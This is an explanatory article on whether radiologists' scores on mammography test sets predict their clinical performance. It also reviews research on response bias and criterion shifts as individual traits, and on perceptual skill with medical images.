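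Miglioretti and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. Rutter and Taplin tested 27 American radiologists and found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity but no evidence of one for sensitivity. BaoLin Soh and colleagues studied 20 readers and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between several measures at work and two test scores, but none with specificity on the test. Scott and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures among 39 British readers. These studies were small and disagree about which measures are related, so some of the higher correlations are probably due to chance.

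A much larger comparison covered 452 readers in England's breast screening programme, who regularly take tests of 60 difficult cases. The correlation between their results on the test and at work was 0.18 for the cancer detection rate and 0.15 for the recall rate. The testing scheme had flagged 56 of these readers for unusually poor scores. At work, the flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the others found 7.9. Rates within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a randomly chosen flagged reader would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen unflagged reader about 63% of the time. A poor score is therefore a reasonable basis for reviewing someone's work, but only weak evidence that they do it badly.

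### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists' performance at work is hard to compare with their performance on a test if the mammograms are different, so some researchers have tested radiologists on images they had already read at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms from their own clinics, mixed with others that none of them had read. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and they had also differed less from one another there.

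Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography: Test Set Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting*, reached a more favourable conclusion about tests. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 mammograms they had reported on in the previous five years. Some did the test at their usual workstation and some in a laboratory that imitated it. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure agreement between each reader's old and new ratings, and compared it with the agreement of five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions.

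| Readings compared | W | Approximate rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and test at the usual workstation | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Work and test in the laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Work and laboratory test without earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical laboratory tests | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Values of W can look misleadingly high because, for two sets of ratings, unrelated answers give a W of about 0.5. Doubling W and subtracting one gives roughly the ordinary rank correlation. That correlation was about 0.45 between the tests and readers' earlier work, compared with 0.54 when the same person took the same test twice. The test was therefore almost as good a guide to a reader's past decisions as it could be, given that experts often judge the same case differently on different occasions.

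This doesn't contradict the weak correlations in the American study. Soh and colleagues measured whether a reader would make the same decisions about the same mammograms again, while Miglioretti and colleagues measured whether the better readers at work were also the better readers on a test with other women's mammograms. Even if a reader repeats most of her decisions, that doesn't show how she ranks among her colleagues.

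The two studies of rereading seem to disagree about whether people do better at work or on a test. Gur and colleagues found better performance at work. The Australian readers' typical sensitivity was higher on the tests, although the increase wasn't statistically significant. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which may explain why they did better in the clinic.

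The Australian increase may come from how the researchers chose the mammograms. They aimed to give each reader 10 cancers that the reader had found and 10 that the reader had missed, so sensitivity at work on these cancers was 50% by design. Suppose a reader finds 95% of easy cancers and 65% of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each, so her true sensitivity is 80%. On the test, she should find about 83% of the cancers she found before and about 69% of the ones she missed, because some of those misses were bad luck. Her sensitivity would then rise from 50% to 76% without any change in how she reads. Five of the ten sets had fewer missed cancers than planned, so the effect would be smaller in those.

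Rates can also change with how common cancers are, through the prevalence effect described earlier. Miglioretti and colleagues cite an experiment in which Evans and colleagues added 100 cancers to ordinary screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases were cancers. Six radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. The radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were cancers.

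According to the 2025 paper *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that access to a woman's earlier mammograms improves readers' specificity without affecting their sensitivity. A test that leaves out the earlier images would therefore make readers seem more prone to false alarms than they are at work, where they can usually check whether a suspicious patch was there two years earlier.

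Where radiologists take a test seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics and found no significant difference in overall performance. The radiologists weren't randomly assigned to a place, and all of them knew it was a test.

That knowledge may be the most important difference. Recalling a healthy woman on a test frightens nobody and costs nothing, while recall rates at work are subject to limits. Australia's national standards, for example, aim to keep recalls to 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later screenings. Such limits give radiologists a common standard. This fits Gur's finding that they varied less in the clinic, and the American figures, in which specificity ranged from 72% to 98% at work but from 30% to 97% on the tests.

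### Whether bias is a trait

Experiments on memory suggest that much of a person's bias comes from the person rather than the situation, even if radiologists choose a different criterion for a test. In *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait* (Kantner and Lindsay, 2012), students studied 48 words and then tried to pick them out from 48 new ones. They had no reason to favour either answer, and their average c was close to zero. But one student had a c of 1.10, recognising 44% of the old words with hardly any false alarms, and another had a c of −1.01, recognising 92% of the old words but also saying "old" to 73% of the new ones.

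The students then took a second test with different words, 10 minutes later in one experiment and a week later in another. A third experiment, with 143 students, mixed words with paintings. The correlations below adjust for how well each student could tell old items from new.

| First and second tests | Correlation of c | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Words, then words after 10 minutes | 0.67 | 55% |
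| Words, then words after a week | 0.73 | 47% |
| Words, then words (third experiment) | 0.81 | 34% |
| Paintings, then words | 0.64 | 59% |
| Words, then paintings | 0.45 | 80% |
| Paintings, then paintings | 0.31 | 90% |

In the first experiment, the correlation between the two tests was not much lower than the correlation between two halves of the same test, which averaged 0.73. A week's delay made no obvious difference. The correlation was weakest for the students who saw paintings twice, although one would expect it to be strong for them. They did better the second time, and Kantner and Lindsay suggest that some had changed their approach.

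A high correlation between occasions means that people keep roughly the same order, but everyone's c can still change. In the face-matching experiment published in 2026, people became readier to say "same" each time they judged the same photographs, which shows how far the average c can drift in one session. Someone who was more cautious than others at the start could still be more cautious than others at the end, even if their own c had changed considerably.

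The evidence is weaker outside this kind of memory test. Kantner and Lindsay gave students lists of related words and counted how often they recalled a word that fitted the theme but wasn't on the list. In one experiment, students who said "old" readily made this mistake somewhat more often. The correlation with c was −0.32, which leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. In an earlier experiment it was only −0.12, possibly because many of the students had just heard about this memory trick in lectures.

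Bias in the memory test had no detectable relation to caution about general knowledge. In one task, students gave a range of years for historical events, and cautious students might give wider ranges. In another, they could pass on a question instead of risking 10 cents on a wrong answer. The correlations with c, the measure of bias, were 0.12 and 0.06. So a person who needs a lot of evidence before calling a word "old" isn't necessarily cautious in general. The lie-detection studies suggest that people also differ in how suspicious they are of others, but suspicion and reluctance to say "old" may be different traits.

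Some of the stability may come from memory rather than from a preference for one answer. *Individual Differences in Incorrect Responding and the Ability to Discriminate the Source* reports that people who recalled words they hadn't studied also tended to have more false alarms and a different bias in recognition tests. Differences in the ability to tell a real memory from a word that just came to mind entirely explained these links. If that is right, a student may have a low c because unstudied words feel more like memories to them, not because they chose a lenient standard.

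### Who moves the criterion when asked

Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, measured how far people move their criterion when they have a good reason to. In two experiments, 39 people took face-memory tests on 10 days over about six weeks. The experimenters encouraged them to say "old" (seen before) readily in some blocks and to be strict in others, either by offering cash rewards or by changing the proportion of old faces and telling them so.

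Some people moved their criterion a long way every time, and others barely moved it, even on the tenth day. The median correlation between the shifts in two sessions was 0.68 in one experiment and 0.67 in the other, so one session left about 54% of the variance in another unexplained. When neither answer had an advantage, the criterion itself (c) was somewhat less stable, with median correlations of 0.51 and 0.59.

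How far people moved their criterion was unrelated to their usual criterion, c, with median correlations of 0.01 in the first experiment and −0.14 in the second. A radiologist's c therefore may not show whether she would become stricter if asked.

A third experiment, with 172 people, tested whether this willingness carries over between tasks. Participants looked at photographs of scenes and said whether they had seen each scene before (the memory task) or whether it had a person in it (the detection task). They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for one kind of mistake, and the kind that was penalized changed from block to block.

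| | How far the criterion moved | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and detection, first session | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Memory and detection, second session | 0.78 | 0.17 |

People who moved their criterion a long way in one task usually did so in the other. The correlations were still 0.57 and 0.65 when the two tasks came from different sessions. But d′ in one task explained only 2% or 3% of the variance in d′ in the other. Each person answered 256 questions per task in each session, so chance probably isn't the main reason this figure is so low.

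Layher and colleagues also looked for other traits that might explain why some people move their criterion more than others. They tested working memory and impulse control, and used a game in which people earn money by pumping up a balloon that could burst. None of their tests or questionnaires was reliably linked to how much people moved their criterion. People who hardly moved it still set extreme criteria for saying they were highly confident, so the researchers think these people could have moved it further but were unwilling to.

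The participants were mostly students playing for small sums. A radiologist who ignores advice to recall fewer women may have better reasons, including the consequences for a woman whose cancer she misses. But the results suggest that giving everyone in a department the same instruction will change some people's decisions much more than others'.

### Whether skill carries over between tasks

The low correlation for d′ isn't surprising, because remembering a scene and spotting a person in it are different skills. Psychologists have looked for a more general ability by asking people to recognise unfamiliar objects, so that nobody has an advantage from experience. According to *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, in a test of this kind by Richler and colleagues, performance with one category of new object shared 23% of its variance with performance on a different-looking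 category, but only 10% with recognition of faces or cars. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.32.

There seems to be a general ability, distinct from general intelligence, but it leaves 77% of the variance unexplained even between two similar tests. The same paper introduces a test of finding nodules (small round spots) in chest X-rays. Its designers expected scores to be more closely related to recognition of new objects than of faces, because most people have seen thousands of faces but hardly any chest X-rays.

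Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, tested whether general object recognition ability helps people learn to judge medical images. In the first study, participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous over 60 trials, with feedback on only the first 10. Their object recognition ability was unrelated to their performance, and unreliable tests did not explain this. In the second study, some participants received feedback on all 60 trials. In that group, people who were better at recognising objects classified the cells more accurately.

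One interpretation is that the ability helps people learn from their mistakes, and makes little difference if they never find out about them. A hospital that used such a test to choose trainees might then see little benefit unless it also gave them plenty of feedback. Miglioretti and colleagues note that many radiologists in the United States read relatively few mammograms and don't do the follow-up examinations of the women they recall, so they have few chances to learn which of their decisions were right.
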